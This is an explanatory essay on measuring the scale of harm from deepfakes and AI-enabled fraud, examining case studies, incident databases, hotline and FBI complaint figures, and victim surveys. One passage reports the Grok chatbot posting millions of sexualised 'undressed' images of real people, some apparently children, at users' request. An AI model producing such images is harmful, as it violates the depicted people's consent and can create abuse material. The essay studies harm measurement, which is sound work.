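# Measuring the scale of harm from AI-generated fake content, fraud and deepfakes

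## What the International AI Safety Report found missing

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered with AI, in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did or said. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user opened a forum for swapping the faces of actresses into pornographic videos. Since then, fraudsters have used cloned voices and faces to get money out of companies and families. Other people, some of them schoolchildren, have made sexual deepfakes, which are sexual or nude images or videos of a real person produced without that person's consent. There is little doubt that this happens, but much less is known about how often it happens, how badly it hurts people, and how much of it would have happened without AI.

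The *International AI Safety Report* is a government-backed review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies, so where it finds no evidence, the literature probably contains little or none.

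The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025, section 2.1.1) sorts the harm that fake content does to individuals into four kinds. Fraud includes using a cloned voice to authorise a payment. Blackmail means making compromising material, such as intimate images, and threatening to release it unless the victim pays. In sabotage, the offender releases such material to wreck a career or drive somebody out of public life. Psychological abuse is meant to distress the victim and little else, and its victims are often children. Because these categories describe motives, the same image can move from one to another. For example, a boy who makes a nude of a classmate as a cruel joke may later ask her for money.

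The International AI Safety Report has little data on how often harm from AI-generated fake content occurs. Many experts think fake content is increasing, especially sexual content, "but most accounts of such cases remain anecdotal". The gaps are worst for financial fraud, extortion and sabotage. Underreporting may be part of the reason, since institutions hesitate to admit that fraudsters fooled them, and individuals keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Nobody had done the research needed to learn how many victims stay silent, which would require reaching them in some other way.

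The summary of that edition mentions a significant increase in the prevalence of deepfakes online, but the new evidence for this in the body is a UK study in which 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake in the past six months. A single measurement can't show an increase, and seeing a deepfake is not the same as being harmed by one.

A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion. There were more studies of fake content by then, but most evidence of harm still came from incident databases, which are public catalogues of individual cases, and very little came from studies of whole populations. Their list of the least-known harms changed to extortion, child sexual abuse material in schools, and sabotage. Financial fraud is no longer on the list, but this doesn't mean its scale is now known. The section gives no estimate of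 how common AI fraud is, and right after the list they use fraud as their example of something victims hesitate to report. The table of harms now calls sabotage "defamation", with the same definition, while the list of gaps keeps the old name.

### What "scale" can mean

The harm is hard to measure partly because "scale" can refer to at least seven different quantities. An *incident* is one event of harm or near-harm recorded in a database, however many people it hurts. A *report* here is one submission to a hotline, police unit or complaint centre; one event can produce dozens of reports or none. *Exposure* means having seen fake content, whether or not it harmed the viewer. *Victimisation* means having been depicted, deceived, threatened or robbed by someone using fake content. Exposure and victimisation are easy to confuse, and Bengio and colleagues put them in a single bullet point: 15%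 of UK adults have seen pornographic deepfakes, and 2.2% of respondents in ten countries say that someone made intimate fakes of them.

*Prevalence* turns victimisation into a rate:

prevalence = people victimised during a period ÷ people in the population

A rate is meaningful only if the population and period are fixed before counting starts. *Reported loss* is the money that complainants say they lost, as recorded by the body that took the complaint. It excludes unreported losses and is zero for harms that cost no money. *Severity*, meaning how bad the harm is for each victim, has no agreed unit.

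Each of these counts also needs a rule for deciding whether AI was involved, a problem called *AI attribution*. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, describe an early case in which the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier after a phone call from a man who sounded just like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the voice was synthetic but released no recording or other proof. Counting this case means accepting the insurer's word, but a rule that required forensic evidence would exclude nearly all fraud by phone call, because hardly any victims could supply it. Counts can also miss fraud that did involve AI. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, points out that voice-clone fraud is counted under business email compromise, the older crime of posing as a boss or supplier to divert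 a payment.

Now suppose attribution were perfect. The total would cover all harm in which offenders used AI, and that is still larger than the harm AI is responsible for. *Added harm* is the part that would not have happened otherwise:

added harm = harm that occurred − harm that would have occurred without AI

No database records how much harm would have occurred without AI. Estimating it requires judging what offenders would have done instead, such as forging an email, editing a photo by hand or giving up. This is why Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to assess how much AI increases the overall risk, even though the number of recorded incidents is rising.

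Raza is more confident, calling synthetic media a "force multiplier" because voice-clone scams did not exist at today's volume before consumer voice tools. This is a reply to the objection that scams succeed through ordinary manipulation and that abusive images spread because of platforms and social pressure. But the claim about scams is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether the same gangs were already taking similar sums from the same families using human impersonators and poor phone connections. The argument is stronger for sexual deepfakes made by pupils, who probably could not have produced them in any quantity before.

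### Two cases

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of a company's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. He was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quoted a police superintendent as saying that everyone else on the call was an impersonation, and that the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) converted to $25.6 million. Police received a report on 29 January. In May, the engineering and design firm Arup confirmed that it was the company and said, in a statement printed by Dezeen, that its finances and operations had not suffered.

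The other case comes from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where two boys, both then 14, used AI to turn photos of girls, mainly from Instagram, into nudes. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that they made about 350 images, showing at least 59 girls under 18 and other victims. The Express (2026) counted 48 classmates at Lancaster Country Day School and 12 acquaintances. The school had received a complaint through a tip programme in November 2023, but the suspect denied it, according to WHYY's *AI photos showing girl students with nude bodies roil private school*. Some parents found out the following May and learned that the pictures had been in a chat room. In March 2026 both boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. The sentence was probation, community service and $12,000 in restitution, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's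 *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*.

USA Today's *Two boys made deepfake porn of 60 girls* (2026) puts the school's enrollment at just over 600, which is enough for a rough comparison of size.

| Measure | Arup | Lancaster | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Reports | 1 known, to police | At least 1 early tip; later total unclear | Unclear |
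| Exposure | People on the calls | Everyone who opened the images in the chat room | Probably Lancaster |
| Victimisation | One firm robbed, one employee deceived, a few colleagues depicted | About 60 girls depicted | Lancaster |
| Prevalence | Under 0.1% of staff | About 8% of pupils | Lancaster |
| Reported loss | $25.6 million | None on record | Arup |
| Severity per victim | About $1,400 per employee, with business as usual | Dozens of girls describing trauma in court | Lancaster, on most views |

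Measured by money lost, the Arup case ranks first and the Lancaster case counts as zero. An incident database counts each as one incident. Court records would give a third result, because CrimeWatch's list of charges against one of the Lancaster boys includes 59 counts each of four offences, more than 200 in total.

Both rates in the prevalence row come from places that are in the table only because something happened there, so the 8% at one school can't be generalized to other schools. The school cases that become public aren't a representative sample either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found two more Pennsylvania districts where prosecutors had charged juveniles over sexual images, and at least one was a suspected AI case. Officials in both districts declined to comment because juvenile proceedings are confidential. The Lancaster hearings were open because the boys admitted charges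 that would have been felonies for adults. The public therefore hears most about the more serious cases, which may help explain why abuse material in schools was added to the 2026 list of gaps.

AI attribution is unusually good in both cases. It rests on a police investigation in Hong Kong and on admissions in court in Pennsylvania. (One detail is untidy: The Standard has police saying that other Arup employees were also told to attend the meeting, so it isn't quite settled how many real people were on the call.)

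The harm a deepfake adds depends on what would have happened without it. The Arup fraud began with an ordinary phishing message, and the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Let *p* be the chance that the employee would have paid without any deepfake. The expected added loss is then (1 − *p*) × $25.6 million, which is about $23 million if *p* is 10% and $2.6 million if it is 90%. The employee's early suspicion suggests a low *p*, but the long record of successful email fraud is a reason not to set it too low. The Lancaster estimate is less uncertain, because the two 14-year-olds could have bullied their classmates in other ways but probably wouldn't have produced 350 fake nudes by hand.

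### Where the 96% comes from

The most solid-looking number in the 2026 edition rests on a single study. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary, "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic," but they cite only a 2019 count that Ajder and colleagues made for Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company in Amsterdam.

They collected data in June and July 2019 and counted 14,678 videos. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 95.8% of the total. The remaining 622 came from YouTube and three other video platforms.

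The counting rule varied by site. On the dedicated sites, the team counted everything, including the contents of two sites where some videos may not have involved AI. On the mainstream pornography sites, they mostly searched for "deepfake" and recorded the number of results. On YouTube, the same search returned too many videos about deepfakes, so they counted only videos on channels that mainly publish deepfakes. This is reasonable, but it leaves out face swaps on other YouTube channels, which raises the pornographic share. In IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Ajder conceded that the team had largely skipped the dark web. They also had not gone much beyond English-language sites.

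Even a perfectly accurate figure for the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic would not show how many victims there are. The company said the thousands of pornographic videos depicted "hundreds of female celebrities", and ten women appeared in more than 100 videos each. The share rises if a fan uploads another hundred clips of the same actress and falls if YouTube fills up with comic face swaps, but the number of victims stays the same in both cases. The count also covered only videos on public sites, so it would have missed the still images that boys made of the Lancaster girls, as well as the Arup call.

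In 2019, 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder* (2021), the study's lead author said that easier tools had shifted the main target from celebrities to private individuals. He still put image abuse at 90 to 95%, but he had changed the denominator to malicious uses of synthetic media.

The first edition of the Safety Report gave the number's date but misreported the source's data. It said that 81% of deepfake abuse on YouTube targeted female entertainers and 12% targeted female politicians. In the Deeptrace data, those are the shares of entertainers and politicians of either sex, in non-pornographic videos whose subjects were 61% male. The 2026 edition removed that mistake but also removed the date. It now makes the claim in the present tense, using data almost three years older than DALL-E 2, the earliest image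 generator shown in the same section.

Politicians in Northern Ireland have repeated the figure, as well as a different one, 98%, from a cybersecurity firm's 2023 report. FactCheckNI judged that both had evidence behind them. In 2019, two academics, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, told IEEE Spectrum that the next count should be peer-reviewed and led by a university.

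## Recorded cases: incident databases, hotline reports and fraud complaints

Many of the numbers published since the Deeptrace count come from organisations that record cases. These organisations depend on journalists, companies or victims to tell them what happened, so their totals go up when more people report harm, as well as when there is more harm.

### How a case gets into an incident database

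The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a case, normally by sending a link to a news article. If an editor decides that the article describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, they either open a new incident or add the article to an existing one, so the Arup call would count as one incident even if fifty articles covered it.

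The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automates this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Its software scans world news, picks out articles about harm from AI, and groups those that seem to cover the same event. Software can get through far more news than volunteers can, but it will sometimes group articles wrongly, for example by counting a story that runs for months as several incidents, or two similar school cases in one week as one.

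Both methods start from published articles, so what they record is roughly:

recorded incidents = events × share that the press covers × share of those that editors or software pick up

Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. That total covers AI of every kind, not only fake content. The increase may reflect more harm, but it could also come from newspapers reporting a larger share of the same amount of harm. Editors may also lose interest in a type of incident once it is familiar, such as boys making nude fakes of their classmates, and the count would then level off even if the harm kept growing.

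Changes in reporting rules can affect a total even more than press coverage does. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required technology companies to report child sex trafficking to the national child-protection hotline. Platforms sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the new law, so these figures don't show that trafficking itself grew twelvefold.

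### The hotline's 1.5 million AI reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs a hotline called the CyberTipline. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material there once they become aware of it, and the public can also send reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for the year, about 170,000 of them from the public. About 77% of all reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, so the total is not a count of American cases.

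NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The count rose 14-fold in 2024 and 22-fold in 2025, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division and turned out not to be about AI-generated content.

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that the hotline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. The press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence of an alarming increase. According to Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data,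 comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images of real children. It had set the scanner to match loosely, which produced what a spokesperson called "a high percentage of false positives". So at least 78% of the AI reports in that half-year involved no AI-generated images, and an unknown number involved no abuse material at all.

Amazon's statement covered only the 380,000 reports from early 2025. It is probably also true of the rest of the 1.1 million, since NCMEC describes all of them as potential abuse material in training data. The reports were of little use to the police because they contained no actionable information about offenders or victims.

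NCMEC has since broken down the other reports:

| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports, excluding Amazon's |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users uploading a file and adding a text prompt to try to generate such material | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
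| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000+ |

These add up to about 330,000, roughly five times the 2024 total. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the 2024 total may include some or all of the 30,759 reports Amazon's AI division sent that year. If all of them counted as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose about ninefold. Either way, reports increased substantially, but well below the 22-fold increase in the headline figures.

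The number of these reports that involve new abuse imagery depends on which rows one counts. NCMEC's annual report says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. That is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 rows, so four-fifths of it comes from users who applied AI to an existing abuse file. NCMEC's page on generative AI describes this group as using AI "to engage or alter" a file, which is broader than generating one. The 7,000 reports are the clearest cases, and they make up less than 0.5% of the 1.5 million. But 7,000 is surely too low an estimate of the reports in which somebody had made such material, since some of the 133,000 unclear reports must also involve it.

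Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed NCMEC and several companies for an earlier study, blames the reporting form, which has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it for new AI-generated images, for old abuse images in training data, for text prompts asking for abuse material, and for known images that a user uploads with a prompt. These reports all look the same unless the company adds an explanation in the free-text box. She wants the form to include a question about what part AI played.

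NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system over several years, partly to allow more detail. But it said that companies decide what to disclose, and that a better form won't help if they leave out the information. Amazon had not even supplied the files or their fingerprints.

Both are partly right. A box marked "found in training data" would probably have prevented the episode, since Amazon knew what it was scanning, but companies neglect the boxes they already have. Since October 2023 they have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated, and by the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000. NCMEC's staff had labelled more than 158,000, about 14 times as many. Counts based on the companies' flags were therefore far too high for reports and far too low for files.

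Two months before NCMEC published its breakdown, Pfefferkorn wrote that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it are very low in volume. She was right about the Amazon spike, but the 182,000 reports and 158,000 labelled files make "very low" hard to defend. Those numbers don't measure growth in the material itself, because companies may have started looking harder.

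NCMEC also has something close to a victim count: more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material. One of its pages dates these to 2024 and 2025, and the other to the period since 2023. This must be a small fraction of the true number, because the two boys in Lancaster alone made images of at least 59 girls under 18 in and around one school, equal to more than a fifth of NCMEC's total.

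The 2026 figures may be no easier to compare with those for 2025. NCMEC says that Amazon's AI division and X.AI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sent more useful reports in early 2026. If Amazon also stops reporting its false matches, the AI total could fall by a million even if offenders do nothing differently.

### The FBI's $893 million

For fraud, the closest equivalent is the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims report online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to count complaints related to AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

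| 2025 | AI-related | All complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Reported loss | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |
| Mean loss per complaint | $39,946 | $20,699 | n/a |

The mean loss is almost twice as high for AI-related complaints as for all complaints, mostly because a larger share of them involve investment fraud. Investment fraud costs victims about $118,500 per complaint, far more than most crimes in the data, and it makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the means are about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. Within investment fraud, the mean for AI-related complaints is somewhat higher than usual, at about $145,000. This doesn't necessarily show that AI makes fraudsters more effective, because they may also put more effort into a convincing video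 when the victim is rich.

The breakdown of AI complaints by crime is incomplete. The listed crimes account for 13,496 complaints, or 60% of the AI total, and 89% of the losses. The FBI does not explain the gap, but the table for all complaints has a similar one, so many complaints probably never received one of the listed crime types.

The FBI defines an AI-related complaint as one that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The bureau told The Register, a technology news site, that it relies on complainants' statements and the keywords they use, according to Shadow AI Watch. The standard for attributing a case to AI was very different in the Arup case, which police investigated.

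The keyword method misses any victim who did not notice the AI, and victims are unlikely to notice a good voice clone. The FBI may well be right that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the evidence it gives doesn't show this. It cites the difference between the $632 million lost in AI-related investment fraud and the more than $8 billion lost in investment fraud overall, which would be just as large if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

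The method can also count cases that don't involve AI. If a fraudster advertises an "AI trading bot" that does not exist and the victim describes the advertisement, the complaint mentions AI even if the fraudster never used it. A victim may also wrongly guess that a caller's voice was synthetic. The FBI has published no check of how often such errors occur. If a fifth of the AI-related investment losses came from complaints of this kind, excluding them would lower the total by about $126 million. Conversely, if AI played a part in a quarter of all investment fraud losses, the figure for that crime alone would be about $2.2 billion.

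The $893 million may include losses that didn't involve AI, because a mention of AI in a complaint confirms very little. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling" and the AI component "confirmed", but neither description is quite right. My guess is that the figure is still more likely to be too low than too high, since CyberScoop points out that the centre counts only what people submit and that an unknown number of victims never report their losses.

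The Consumer Federation of America has tried to account for victims who don't report. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) gives the federation's estimates that online crime cost about seven times what people reported to the FBI, and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The second estimate is also about seven times the FBI's figure for AI-enabled fraud, so the federation seems to have used the same multiplier for both. That estimate is sound only if victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other victims, and if the keyword method is accurate. Surveys can test the first assumption by asking people directly, as Gallup did for its own estimate of losses.

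The FBI's number includes losses to romance fraudsters who use a chatbot to write their messages, and it counts the whole loss rather than only the part that AI added, so even a perfect version would not measure the cost of deepfakes. Business email compromise, the category that covers frauds like the one against Arup, accounts for only 135 of the AI-related complaints and $30 million of the losses. One more case the size of Arup would have raised that sum by 85%, so a year-to-year change may reflect little more than one or two very large thefts.

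Extortion is the second most common crime in the AI table, with 1,764 complaints, but it accounts for only 0.3% of the AI-related losses. Complainants aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints and reported losing a total of $126,391. Adding these complaints to NCMEC's reports would count some cases twice, because the FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC in 2025.

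### Counting the images themselves

Researchers can avoid the problem of who reports what by counting images directly. They had an unusual opportunity around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs and Grok was posting the results in public. (The legal action that followed belongs with the laws on deepfakes.)

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an estimate in January 2026. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days, and used an AI tool to help classify them. About 65% were photorealistic sexualised images of people, and 101 images appeared to show children. Scaling up is simple:

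estimated total = share of the sample × 4.6 million

This gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The sampling error is about ±1% for the total and ±20% for the number of images of children.

The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The group counted images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so the 3 million includes many that are less explicit than nudes. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of all the images it posted.

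Neither number is a count of victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real women from images of invented people or pictures that users had edited of themselves. One woman may also appear in hundreds of images, and nobody has measured the average number of images per victim. If it were ten, 3 million images would mean at most 300,000 victims, and if it were a hundred, at most 30,000.

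Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assess the material under UK law. In 2023, the foundation studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 were. Counting all the images posted that month would have given a figure almost seven times as high.

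In January 2026 the foundation reported that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category in UK law. Much of the increase is probably real, because video generators improved greatly over that time and the count comes from analysts rather than automated flags or loose scanners. But analysts can count only the videos they find and recognise as AI-generated, and recognising them gets harder as the generators improve. A few prolific offenders could also account for many of the videos.

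## Victim surveys: how many people are affected

A hotline or complaint centre can't count victims who tell nobody. A survey can reach some of them by asking everyone in a sample the same questions, and the answers can also be used to estimate prevalence. But because few people have been victims, small errors in who answers, or in how they understand the question, can change the result a great deal.

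### Two surveys of adults

The 2.2% in the 2026 Safety Report comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. The Safety Report describes the 2.2% as people who had intimate deepfakes made of them, but only 1.2% of respondents reported that. In the same survey, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent a deepfake of them, 1.2% said someone had threatened to, and 2.2% reported at least one of the three. It is odd that sharing was reported as often as creation, since a deepfake must be made before it can be shared. About 1 percentage point of the 2.2% must come from people who reported sharing or a threat but not creation.

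The figure also covers only videos. The survey counted respondents as victims if they reported an experience with altered images, then said that it involved a video and that the video was a deepfake. A girl whose classmate made a nude photo of her, as in Lancaster, would not have been counted even if she had been an adult.

Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, a co-author of that paper, led a newer study that appeared in November 2026. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States said somebody had created, shared or threatened to release AI-generated intimate images of them since they turned 18. The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) says Google funded the study. Google's Rebecca Umbach was lead author of the earlier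 paper.

The 2.2% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different sets of countries and the newer definition isn't limited to videos. The comparison is closer within Australia, where the rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Some of that rise is probably real, though still images alone might account for much of it. The newer answers may also have been collected earlier than they appear to have been, because RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* dates the project to 2024. In that case, they don't cover the Grok episode.

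Both surveys used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys, usually for payment. Neither used a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. For the 2023 survey, the polling company YouGov filled quotas, and the researchers then weighted the answers by age, gender and location. Quotas and weighting can't correct for whatever makes people join a panel, or leave a survey when they learn it is about intimate images. Umbach and colleagues saw a possible sign of this self-selection in South Korea, where an unusually high share of respondents were bisexual.

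### Surveys of children

UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL ran a project with a stronger design. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries, using household samples that covered 91 to 100% of the national population. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The figure is a projection from the roughly 11,000 children surveyed to all internet users of that age in the 11 countries, so it is neither a count of disclosures nor a world total.

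UNICEF adds that the rate was one in 25 in some of the countries. In a sample of 1,000 children, that would be about 40, and the margin of error would be at least ±1.2 percentage points. A much larger figure from the same project, roughly one in five children, covers online sexual abuse of every kind (The Next Web, *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social media*).

An Australian survey produced another "one in 25" figure, but this one includes people whose close friend was the victim, so one victim with five friends could count six times. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, questioned 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. The Australian politician Kate Chaney gives the "one in 25" figure in *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026),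 published on her website. For respondents' own experiences, the paper's figures imply a rate of 2.2%, or about one in 45.

The "one in four" is a share of cases. In the survey, 6.4% said that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent, and 26% of those said that AI was involved:

6.4% × 26% ≈ 1.7% of respondents, or about 32 people

The 26% is based on so few people that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%. The question about AI was also broad, mentioning altered voices and chatbots as well as images. But Cubitt and colleagues counted everyone who didn't know whether AI was involved as a "no", which probably makes their figure too low.

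ICMEC Australia, the charity that helped fund the study, calls the sample nationally representative in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026). The researchers recruited participants from an online panel, using quotas for age, sex and place of residence. They sent 39,196 invitations, and fewer than one in 20 of the people invited were included in the results.

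The study offers a rare hint about whether AI cases add to the total harm. In a 2021 survey that used the same screening questions, 7.6% of young Australians reported that someone had shared their sexual images without consent, compared with 6.4% in 2026. If AI cases had simply added to the older kind, the total should have risen. Perhaps some offenders switched from real images to fake ones. But Cubitt and colleagues attribute the gap between the surveys to sampling differences, which could easily hide a rise of one or two percentage points.

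| Survey | Sample | Period | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Opt-in panel, adults in 10 countries | Since age 18 | Deepfake video made, shared or threatened | 2.2% |
| RMIT-led study | Opt-in panels, adults in 3 countries | Since age 18 | AI-generated intimate image made, shared or threatened | 7% |
| UNICEF | Household samples, ages 12–17 in 11 countries | Past year | Image turned into a sexual deepfake | About 4% in the worst-affected countries |
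| Cubitt and colleagues | Online panel with quotas, ages 16–18 in Australia | Before age 18 | Sexual image shared without consent, with AI involved | 1.7% |

Exposure is far more common than any of these: the Safety Reports give UK figures of 43% for deepfakes of any kind and 15% for pornographic ones. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 18% of respondents in the RMIT-led study said they had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes.

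### False positives and victims who never find out

Suppose that *p* is the true share of victims in a population. The survey's *sensitivity* is the share of real victims whom it records as victims, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly records as victims. Then:

measured rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

When *p* is small, nearly everybody belongs to the group that can produce false positives. If 1% of non-victims tick the wrong box, misunderstand the question or answer as a joke, they make up almost half of a measured 2.2%. Solving for *p* gives the following:

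| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True rate if measured rate is 2.2% | True rate if measured rate is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 100% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.4% | 12.2% |

These error rates are only illustrations, but misunderstanding is a real possibility. In 2023, just 28% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography before the survey explained it. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) also found low familiarity among the 7,231 people in the newer dataset. Someone who doesn't know the technology may mistake an ordinary edited photo for an AI fake.

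The last row of the table allows for victims who never learn about the images. A man who makes a fake of a colleague for his own gratification has good reason not to tell her. Umbach and colleagues add that offenders may share such material only in closed groups on sites like Discord. Victim surveys cannot detect these cases, however good the sample, and nobody knows how many there are.

False positives could account for nearly all of the 2.2% figure. The 7% figure is much less vulnerable to this error. For the true figure to be as low as 2%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 5%, which seems high even for an opt-in panel.

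### Why more men than women report it

In the RMIT-led study, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported abuse. This is surprising, because counts of the images themselves consist overwhelmingly of women. The 2023 survey had the same pattern on a smaller scale:

| Deepfake video | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.2 |
| Threatened | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| Shared | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 (may be chance) |

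Umbach and colleagues point out that most online deepfake videos show actresses and musicians, who rarely answer surveys. Counts of videos are therefore a poor guide to ordinary women's risk, but the focus on celebrities doesn't explain why ordinary men would be at higher risk than ordinary women.

Their other suggestion is blackmail. A blackmailer may send a fake to the victim without publishing it, so it wouldn't appear in a count of public images. Earlier research also found that men are more often the targets of sexual extortion. This explanation fits the small gap for sharing, but it fits less well with the gap for threats, which should be the largest of the three if blackmail were the main cause. The margins of error are too wide to settle the matter.

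Women may also be less likely to find out, because a picture can circulate among strangers without the woman knowing, whereas a blackmail victim always knows about the image. If every man depicted knew about it, about 63% of the women depicted would have to be unaware for women to be victims as often as men in the newer survey, which is high but conceivable.

Men might also give more false answers than women. For this to explain the whole gap, about 6.7% of male non-victims and no female non-victims would have to report abuse. Careless answers could therefore widen the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

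Offenders' answers seem to support what the men said. Hedrih found that respondents who had shared sexual deepfakes more often reported sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%). But the same people answered both sets of questions, so anyone who ticked "yes" throughout would be counted as both an offender and a victim. The survey of Australian teenagers provides stronger evidence because it used a separate sample. AI was involved in 27% of boys' experiences of online sexual victimisation and 9% of girls'. Girls had more such experiences overall, so this works out at about 2.8% of all boys and 1.7% of all girls, though these estimates rest on only about 40 people.

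Men probably make up a large share of the victims who know what happened to them, but the surveys can't show whether men are a majority of all the people depicted. A higher rate among men also doesn't mean that they suffer more harm in total, since women in the RMIT-led study reported more fear for their safety and worse effects on their health.

### Fraud: the $68 billion estimate

For fraud there is a large probability sample. The polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026, using a panel that Gallup recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) defines a scam as being deceived into losing money, and 5.8% said this had happened to them personally in 2025. The estimate of total losses is a simple product:

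5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 mean loss ≈ $68 billion

The percentage is fairly reliable, but the mean loss isn't, because it comes from only about 300 victims. Each person in the sample represents roughly 52,000 adults, so a single victim who lost $100,000 adds about $5 billion to the national total. Someone who typed $50,000 instead of $5,000 would add more than $2 billion. The median loss, which also includes scams against other members of the household, was $500. If every victim had lost $500, the total would be under $8 billion, so most of the $68 billion comes from a minority of large losses. Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion for the total.

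The interval leaves out some losses that would raise the total. Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household and couldn't count losses that people had forgotten or preferred not to mention.

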